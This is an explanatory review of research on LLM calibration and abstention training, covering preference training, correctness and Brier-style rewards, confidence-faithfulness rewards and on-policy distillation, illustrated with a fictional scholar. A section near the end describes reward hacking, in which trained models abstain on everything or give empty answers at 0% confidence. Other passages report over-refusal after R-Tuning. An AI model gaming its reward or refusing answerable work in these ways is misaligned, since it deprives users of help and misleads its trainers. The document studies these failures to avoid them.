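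Part of this conflict may come from the data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a model trained to predict text to be calibrated on questions like those in its training data, and Alpaca's short, similar tasks may be too unlike exam questions. That could explain why imitation harmed calibration in Zhu and colleagues' model. Whether training on preferences does further harm remains unclear, because the two comparisons also differ in algorithm, starting model and the number of parameters trained.

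### Asking the model for a number

A model with distorted token probabilities may still state a sensible confidence when asked. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on several chat models of the time. Many people cite the result as a comparison with token probability, but the companies didn't supply those figures for most of the models. Tian and colleagues instead asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer. They compared this with the confidence that the model stated alongside a single answer, and with the confidence in its best guess when it had to list four guesses and give a probability for each. The table shows the ECE of each method:

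| Model and questions | Share of ten answers | Stated with one answer | Stated with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1, trivia | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, science | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's underlying probabilities, and listing alternative answers often improved it a great deal. Preference training could still have damaged those probabilities. A model can answer "Oslo" ten times out of ten and still state 70% confidence, because the number is a separate piece of text with its own training history.

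Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was much worse calibrated in the newer models they tested. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE of stated percentages was 0.173 before post-training and 0.414 after it, in the chat format. But they asked the model for its confidence in each of four options in turn, three of them wrong, whereas Tian and colleagues asked about answers the model had chosen itself. The Llama result therefore reflects both how readily the model endorses wrong answers it is given and how well it judges its own.

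They also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier reply than when it comes from the user. The difference averaged 18 percentage points for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". A developer can use this without retraining by copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. Doing so lowered ECE by an average of 0.18 for stated percentages.

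### When the reward favours high numbers

Preference training can distort stated confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies from a benchmark for reward models and attached random confidence scores. When two copies of a reply differed only in that score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 than to the copy with 0 to 3. This happened even for replies that the benchmark marked as the worse of the pair.

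Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. PPO improved calibration, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE), in nine of 12 tests of Llama 3 8B. On school maths problems with written reasoning, for example, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident at every level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence must have risen from about 98.5% to 99.6%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more.

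In that version of PPO, the training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had little chance to affect training. Leng and colleagues then added the request to some of the prompts and kept the same reward model. ECE was higher than after ordinary PPO in nine of the 12 tests. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, it was 0.548 instead of 0.425 when the model answered without written reasoning. This is better evidence of harm than the comparison between imitation and PPO, because the main change was that the model now earned rewards for replies containing a confidence score.

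They propose two repairs:

- **PPO-M** gives the reward model further training. It sees each chosen and each rejected reply with both a high and a low confidence score, and learns to prefer the high score on chosen replies and the low score on rejected ones.
- **PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the stated confidence, scores the remaining reply, and compares the result with a running average.

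PPO-C's adjusted reward is

r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score without the confidence statement, a is the running average, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If "2 June" scores one point below average, adding "90% sure" costs the model a further 0.8 points, while adding "10% sure" earns back 0.8.

Results for Llama 3 8B on a multiple-choice test of common sense, without written reasoning, were as follows:

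| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

Both repairs lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, and in a separate test conversational ability stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. But AUROC did not improve here, so the models became less confident overall without their confidence getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M improved this discrimination in some other tests, raising Mistral 7B's AUROC on maths problems from 0.52 to 0.60.

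Unlike the Brier score, PPO-C's reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best policy is to state 100% whenever the reply is likely to beat the average and 0% otherwise. Both repairs also use the reward model's training data or scores as a substitute for correctness. The trainer therefore needs no answer key, but a false answer that raters like can still earn a reward for high confidence.

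### Further training after preferences

A trainer with an answer key can correct the model's probabilities more directly. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on the right answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions, which is ordinary imitation. On new questions from the same sources, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.195 to 0.024, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.113. On a science test from a different source, the two methods were about equal for this model, at 0.069 and 0.068. For another DPO-trained model, OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuning did far better on the science test, with an ECE of 0.023 compared with 0.116 for temperature scaling.

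Xiao and colleagues picked models with notably poor calibration, which left a lot of room for improvement. They found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was already decently calibrated, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.167 for it on MMLU. All of Xiao and colleagues' calibration tests were multiple choice, so they don't show that the repair would work when the model has to produce the answer itself, such as a person's birthday. Xie and colleagues also recommend a round of imitation after reinforcement learning to restore reliable confidence.

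*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a model's own confidence to create preference data, without raters or an answer key. The model generates several solutions to a problem, and a program ranks them by how strongly the model's token probabilities favour the final answer over the alternatives. The rankings are then used for a further stage of training after RLHF. The paper reports better calibration even in models that started out poorly calibrated. But the method relies only on the model's own probabilities, so a wrong answer that they strongly favour would still rank first.

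## Rewarding right answers and honest abstentions

Correctness-reward training scores answers against a key, so a false answer gets no points even if a rater would like it or the model is confident in it. The trainer still has to decide how many points to give "I don't know", and usually chooses zero.

### One round of GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) repeats four steps, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, set out formally:

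1. The model writes a group of replies to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. A program scores each reply.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
4. Training makes every token of a reply with a positive advantage more probable, and every token of a reply with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits the size of each update, and an optional penalty discourages drift from the starting model.

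Suppose a model writes eight replies about which university Tennby attended. Two say Oslo, which is right, five name other universities, and one says "I don't know". The table compares two ways of scoring them, leaving out the division by the standard deviation:

| Reply | Right-or-wrong score | Minus the average (0.25) | Three-way score | Minus the average (−0.375) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" (two replies) | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.375 |
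| "I don't know" (one) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Another university (five) | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |

Right-or-wrong scores can make a model less likely to abstain, but never more likely. An abstention scores 0, and the average score of a group of replies can't be lower than that. If any reply in the group is right, the average is above 0, and training makes abstaining less probable. If none is right, every reply scores 0, and the model learns nothing from the group.

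With the three-way score, an abstention now beats the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which puts the threshold for answering at about one half. Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one right answer discourages abstention, but this isn't always true. In the example, two right answers and five wrong ones still leave "I don't know" above the average.

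As Goldberg warned, neither score can reward an abstention that the model never writes, and rare abstentions give training little to reward. If a model says "I don't know" once in a thousand replies, a group of eight replies has only a 0.8% chance of containing an abstention, so 1,000 questions about obscure botanists would produce about eight useful groups. Brief imitation training beforehand, or an instruction in the prompt, can produce the first few abstentions.

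### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the damage in four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with an instruction in each prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They used PPO, which compares each score with a prediction from a second network, called a critic, instead of with a group average. They tested the models on unanswerable questions. For one test set, OpenAI's o3-mini altered competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary number, and people checked the results.

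Refusals fell in all four models. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already answered 70% before training, and its refusal rate then fell from 30% to 8%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for refusing those. In each cell below, the first figure follows ordinary training and the second follows training on the mixture:

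| Model | Refused altered maths problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model hardly improved on the maths problems until unanswerable ones made up 30% of its training data, perhaps because it had produced too few refusals to reward. A 50% share was too high for some of the other models, and cut Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%.

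This repair teaches a model to notice faulty questions, which is different from noticing its own ignorance. If a question has an answer that the model can't find, such as Tennby's birthday, "I don't know" still earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Like R-Tuning's refusal rates, the factual results don't show whether the model recognizes its own ignorance, because every test question, such as where all aliens are located, was unanswerable.

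*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of situations. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, including questions with false premises, outdated facts or missing details. One example asks how much Prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A small language model classifies whether each reply abstains, matching human labels 88% of the time.

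The best-known result compares two models trained for long reasoning, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, with the ordinary chat models they started from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. But both reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, so the figure measures the effect of reasoning training in general, not of correctness rewards.

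In the same paper, Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved during imitation and then DPO, and got worse after correctness-reward training. The results were consistent in the 70-billion-parameter version. One exception was questions with missing context, where the sharpest fall came during imitation.

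The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that large reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, the models still have this knowledge after training, and a better reward might train them to act on it.

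Right-or-wrong rewards also affect stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used such rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Average confidence apparently rose from about 93% to nearly 100% in both cases, but on HotpotQA accuracy rose more than confidence did, as in Leng and colleagues' maths test.

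If a model is always certain, its confidence can't help users spot its errors, and AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, in both cases. Ordinary correctness rewards don't always do this damage. When Wu and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-4B on maths, its AUROC on a set of very hard problems rose from 0.715 to 0.786.

### Making a wrong answer worse than none

TruthRL uses the three-way score from the example. Wei and colleagues trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory:

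| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| Imitation of reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | −50.3 |
| Imitation of the model's own selected replies | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | −25.1 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | −13.6 |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | −37.1 |
| RLKF, which rewards refusals outside the model's knowledge | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | −9.8 |
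| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | +10.5 |

Rounding accounts for differences of 0.1 in the last column. TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and kept nearly all the right ones. Training with the right-or-wrong reward produced more right answers but eliminated abstention, as expected from the arithmetic.

Abstaining on every question would score 0 in the last column, so TruthRL was the only method here that did better than always abstaining. Even TruthRL scored below zero on the hardest set, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. The often-quoted fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% comes from an easier setting, in which Llama was given retrieved documents to answer CRAG questions. Right answers also rose in that setting, from 48.8% to 56.6%.

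The comparison with R-Tuning is somewhat unfair. Wei and colleagues labelled a question "unknown" only if the model failed it in all 256 attempts. A model guessing dates at random has about a 50% chance of hitting Tennby's birthday at least once in 256 attempts, so the labelling must have counted many pure guesses as knowledge. R-Tuning might have performed better with a stricter test of what the model knew.

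R-Tuning also transferred badly. On school maths problems, which were not in the training data, the R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. The TruthRL model got 84.6% right, slightly more than the 83.0% before training, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. An and Xu found similar over-refusal after imitation, so two groups' results support this advantage of reinforcement learning, although both groups were promoting their own reinforcement-learning methods.

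Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for an abstention, after also trying −0.5 and +0.5. This follows partly from how they measured success:

| Reward for abstaining in training | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an abstention is worth 0 | Score if it is worth half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

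The last column, calculated from their figures, reverses the order of the top two. A trainer who considers wrong answers especially harmful should therefore reward abstentions more, as the threshold rule implies.

Wei and colleagues also tried using those 256 attempts during reinforcement learning, giving the model 1 point for abstaining on questions labelled "unknown". Adding this reward to the three-way score lowered the CRAG result from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes.

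### Rewarding accurate confidence

A three-way score teaches one decision at one threshold. Damani and colleagues instead have the model state a confidence with every answer, so there is always something to score even if it never says "I don't know". Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives

reward = y − (q − y)²,

where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty.

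If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

When the model reports its true confidence, q = p, the last term is zero and the expected reward is p². If it thinks Oslo has a 30% chance of being right and Bergen 20%, its expected reward is 0.09 for "Oslo, 30%" and 0.04 for "Bergen, 20%". It can't gain by choosing the less likely answer, because p² increases with p from 0 to 1.

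That is not true of every proper scoring rule. Suppose the penalty is logarithmic, so that a right answer costs −log q and a wrong one costs −log(1 − q). The expected reward for an honest model is then

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with the Brier penalty | Expected reward with the logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
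| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model that says Tennby was born on "30 February, 0% sure" earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.30. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a lower expected reward than a deliberately nonsensical one given with 0% confidence.

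The paper's proof gives the general condition. Let λ be the reward for being right, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating confidence p when the answer turns out right or wrong. Better answers always pay if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ

for every p. With the Brier penalty, the left side is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. With the logarithmic penalty, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. The table agrees with this condition, although the last line of the printed derivation drops λ and reverses a sign. A larger λ shrinks the problem without removing it. The expected reward falls as answers improve when p is below 1/(1 + e^λ), which is 27% for λ = 1 but only 0.7% for λ = 5.

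Damani and colleagues confirmed the danger in a toy task, where a model saw at most five draws and had to predict the next from five options, but could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right. With the Brier penalty, it got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, close to the Brier version's 62.1%, so the flaw may matter mainly where most answers are uncertain.

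For the main experiment, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each HotpotQA question, so that the model would meet different degrees of uncertainty. It reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. The last two columns are averages over six datasets that were not used in training:

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
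|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model trained to judge answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and made the model's confidence much more useful. Most of this improvement came from the new reward. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis.

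Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar datasets, at 0.21. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a question from these datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often totaled more than 100%. For example, it might answer "Oslo, 70%" in one reply and "Bergen, 60%" in another.

### Scoring the confidence and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic score but avoids the incentive to answer badly. The model first writes its answer, which then stays fixed. In a separate step it states a confidence from 0 to 10, and training changes only the probabilities of that number, so the model can't learn to write deliberate nonsense for a higher reward. The calculation also keeps the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1, so that a single mistake can't bring an infinite penalty.

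The method is described as a betting game. A logarithmic score penalizes confident errors more heavily than a Brier score does. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence loses about 3.0 points under the logarithmic score and about 0.9 under the Brier score. At 99% confidence, the losses are about 4.6 and 0.98.

On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity had a slightly better ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817). PPO-M and PPO-C, the fixes Leng and colleagues proposed for preference training, don't use an answer key and understandably did poorly in the same test, with ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361.

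The skill transferred only partly. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, ECE did not improve, going from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. ECE on TriviaQA after training also varied between models, at 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.092 for Gemma 2 9B.

### Three ways to follow a threshold

Wu and colleagues, who call their method behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning, began with the open-rubric scoring of Kalai and colleagues and put a random confidence threshold t in each training prompt. The threshold had little effect on the model's behaviour. The model abstained too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1, where it should answer only if certain.

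In their second approach, the model states its confidence and a program handles the threshold. Averaging the score over all thresholds gives the same reward as RLCR. The third approach uses PPO's critic, which learns to predict whether the answer will earn the reward. The critic's final prediction can serve as a confidence score, so the model doesn't have to state one.

They trained Qwen3-4B on maths alone, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. ECE here is a smoothed version of the usual measure:

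| Version | BeyondAIME accuracy | AUROC | ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| Stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 3.1% | 0.734 | 0.665 |

On maths, both trained versions separated their right answers from their wrong ones very well. Wu and colleagues argue from the SimpleQA results that calibration is a skill that transfers even where a model lacks knowledge. The results support this for ranking, where AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, but not for the level of stated confidence, which averaged roughly 50% in a model that was right about 6% of the time.

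A program that used a threshold of 0.5 on that confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain would have chosen correctly on 54% of the questions, whereas abstaining every time would have been correct on 94%. Training on maths had made the model less certain about facts, but it was still far too confident on questions such as a botanist's date of birth.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

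Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, aim instead to make a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence, which they estimate from how consistently it gives the same answer. They call this match faithfulness. A model that answers "Bergen" nine times out of ten and says it is 90% sure is perfectly faithful, even though the answer is wrong and Tennby studied at Oslo.

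Their method, RLMF, adds a second judgement. After the model has answered and stated its confidence in each sentence, it predicts what share of those confidence statements match its internal confidence. If F is the true share and F′ is the prediction, the quality of the self-judgement is

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)².

For replies with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the advantage by 1 + Z. If a reply's faithfulness F is 0.8, a prediction of 0.7 multiplies that part by 1.99, while a prediction of 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.51. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no boost, so a model can't benefit from accurately predicting that its reply is unfaithful. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, factual calibration and format.

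Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets. "Ordinary RL" in the table uses the same rewards without the multiplier. The Brier score compares internal confidence with correctness, and lower is better:

| Model | Training | Faithfulness (1 is perfect) | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Ordinary RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
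| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Ordinary RL | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The largest reported improvement over ordinary RL, 63%, came from Qwen, where ordinary RL had made faithfulness slightly worse. For Llama, the improvement was 9%, and the Brier score was worse than after ordinary RL. RLMF seems good at getting a model to report its own uncertainty, but that helps users avoid made-up answers only if the model is uncertain about the answers it is likely to get wrong.

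A second language model can then turn the numbers into phrases such as "probably" with little loss of faithfulness. Users may find this easier to read than a percentage after every sentence.

### Ways to earn the reward without becoming more honest

Training can produce a model that abstains on every question. Suppose a model gets 30% of its training questions right. Under the three-way score, it would average −0.4 by answering everything and 0 by abstaining on everything. It would score higher still by answering only the questions it knows, but a model that starts to abstain everywhere may never learn to do this. Once all the replies in a group are abstentions, their scores are equal and GRPO gets no learning signal from them. Damani and colleagues warn of a milder version, in which a model learns to abstain on hard questions and so never gets better at them. Trainers should therefore track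 over-refusal throughout training, on questions the original model could answer.

Models rewarded for their stated confidence can also take a shortcut, which is to claim very little. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier penalty alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which is the best possible policy when correct answers earn no reward. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they applied the penalty only to the analysis and the confidence, much as Rewarding Doubt does.

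RLCR's correctness term prevents this collapse, but improvement on hard questions earns little reward. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under a right-or-wrong score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17.

A model that always reports similar confidence can also look well calibrated, as in the earlier example of ten answers. In the experiments of Damani and colleagues, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards reported 85% to 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration looked excellent on one common-sense test because it happened to be right about 90% of the time. Testing on both easy and hard questions reveals when a model's confidence doesn't track its accuracy.

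All of these methods, except the faithfulness part of RLMF, need a program that can recognise a right answer. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers because errors by the checker could destabilise training. For trivia, Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with the reference. By that rule, "14 June 1871" would pass when the reference is "14 March 1871", and the model would be rewarded for confidence in the wrong month. They suggest that a language model or a reward model could check answers instead, which would extend the method to other kinds of answer but bring back the judges' mistakes.

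Longer replies are harder still, because one confidence score has to cover many claims. Wu and colleagues had the model give a confidence score for each step of a maths solution, though the program could check only the final answer. Using the lowest step score as the overall score worked better than multiplying the step scores together. It raised AUROC for individual steps from 0.617 to 0.788, compared with 0.741 for multiplication. With multiplication, a wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence in every step already gets a suitably low overall score of 11%, so training does little to lower the model's confidence in the faulty step. Both methods rely on the solution ending in a result that depends on the earlier steps. A short biography of Tennby has no such result, so a trainer would have to check his birthday, his university and every other claim separately.

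## Correcting the model on its own answers

Once a trainer has checked every claim in a biography of Tennby, a single score throws most of that work away. A correction can tell the model which claim was wrong and what it should have written instead. People use the word "interactive" for three different arrangements of this kind:

- A teacher labels the model's own output. The model writes "2 June", the teacher supplies the reply it should have given, and training changes the parameters, so the effect lasts.
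- A teacher comments in words, such as "You have no record of this man's birthday". The comment affects replies only while it remains in the conversation, unless a trainer turns it into a change of parameters, as Song and colleagues and Hübotter and colleagues do.
- A user objects during a conversation. The model may take back its date, but its parameters stay the same, and the next user who asks can get "2 June" again.

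### Labelling the situations a learner gets into

The idea of labelling a learner's own output predates chat assistants. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* as a way to learn to drive or play games from an expert. It addresses a weakness of plain imitation, where the learner sees only the situations the expert gets into. If the learner errs with probability ε in those situations, it can make up to T²ε extra mistakes over T steps, because one error can lead to situations the demonstrations never covered. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes instead of the 0.1 one might expect.

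DAgger works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the trainer records each situation and what the expert did.
2. The learner trains to imitate the record.
3. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached.
4. The trainer adds these labels to the record, and the learner trains again on all of it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the trainer keeps the version that performs best on a separate test.

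Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A learner that only copied the expert's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it saw, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the learner that only copied often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but it received labels for that situation and learned to get out of it.

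A chat model can get stuck in a similar way. If its demonstrations contain only good replies, its training includes no examples of how to continue after making up a birthday. If the user then asks for Tennby's star sign, the model answers as if 2 June were correct. With DAgger, the expert would read that conversation and write, "I shouldn't have given you a date. I don't know when he was born." The expert would also label the original question with "I don't know". Errors have little room to build up in a one-line answer, so the method should help more with long replies and conversations.

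This method doesn't work if the expert looks up the local history and writes "14 March". The situation comes from the model's own behaviour, but the label has the same flaw that Goldberg finds in ordinary demonstrations. DAgger's mathematical guarantee doesn't help, because it only ensures that the learner matches the expert about as well as any available learner could, and no learner without the date can match an expert who always supplies it.

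The Mario expert also had an advantage over the learner because it was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner had only the screen image but still travelled about 3,000 units on average through stages roughly 4,250 units long, presumably because the screen shows most of what a player needs. By contrast, the question "When was Ivar Tennby born?" contains no clues to the answer.

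The expert has to judge what the model knows before labelling anything, for instance by asking it the same question ten times, as Yang and colleagues did. These labels become outdated as the model changes, whereas in a racing game steering left is correct at a left-hand bend whoever is driving. A trainer who keeps adding to the training data would need to recheck the old admissions of ignorance as well as write new ones.

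*REIN* (2026) avoids stale labels by checking what the model knows during reinforcement learning. The current model answers each question several times, and the question counts as within its knowledge boundary if at least one final answer is correct, even if that answer was a lucky guess. The reward for abstaining depends on the result.

### A grade for every token

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied the same idea to language models, describing it as imitation with an interactive expert. The student model writes a reply. A teacher model, usually a larger one, reads the reply and calculates at each point how probable it would have made each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the version that Thinking Machines uses, the penalty for each token the student wrote is

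log π(token) − log π_T(token),

where π is the student's probability and π_T is the teacher's. A token that the teacher finds much less likely than the student does gets a large penalty.

What this teaches about Tennby depends on the teacher. Suppose the student begins to state a date 98% of the time and says "I don't know" otherwise. One possible teacher has the local history in its prompt. It would state a date 99% of the time, with a 95% chance of choosing 14 March. Another teacher knows no more than the student, but its prompt tells it to abstain when unsure, so it would state a date only 30% of the time. The penalties for "Ivar Tennby's birthday is 2 June" are roughly as follows:

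| Part of the reply | Penalty from the teacher with the local history | Penalty from the teacher that may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to state a date | 0 | 1.2 |
| "2 June" | 3.0 | 0 |

The informed teacher corrects only the date, while the other teacher corrects only the decision to answer. Once the reply has begun "Ivar Tennby's birthday is", the other teacher would guess the date as blindly as the student, so it does not correct 2 June.

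Thinking Machines gives a real example of an error that goes unpenalised in this way. The student treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, ignoring that the ice melts. The teacher penalises the words that begin the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them.

Token-level grades also help when every sampled answer gets the same score. GRPO learns nothing from eight equally wrong dates, but penalizing the token that begins a date makes every alternative more probable, including an "I don't know" that the student hasn't written yet. A little imitation beforehand still helps if the student almost never abstains. Training on token-level grades can also take less computing time. Thinking Machines cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who raised a model's score on a maths competition to 67.6% with 17,920 processor hours of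 reinforcement learning, and to 74.4% with 1,800 hours of on-policy distillation.

The penalty above comes from reverse KL divergence, a measure of the gap between student and teacher that concentrates the student on text that has high probability under the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the opposite measure, forward KL, trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write. A small student can't do that accurately, and may give probability to text the teacher would hardly ever produce, which can lead to made-up content. Reverse KL reduces this risk but makes the replies less varied.

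### When the teacher's confidence doesn't fit the student

A well-informed teacher causes a further problem if the student also has to state its confidence, because the student learns to be overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees extra information, such as a worked solution. A teacher shown that Tennby studied at Oslo will be nearly certain of the answer, and the student learns to write "Oslo, 99% sure" without having seen that information.

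They prove that when the extra information affects the teacher's chance of success, no rule based on the question alone can reproduce that chance. If the information helps, the teacher's confidence will also be too high for the student on average. In their experiments, ordinary distillation raised average confidence every time, although accuracy rose by more.

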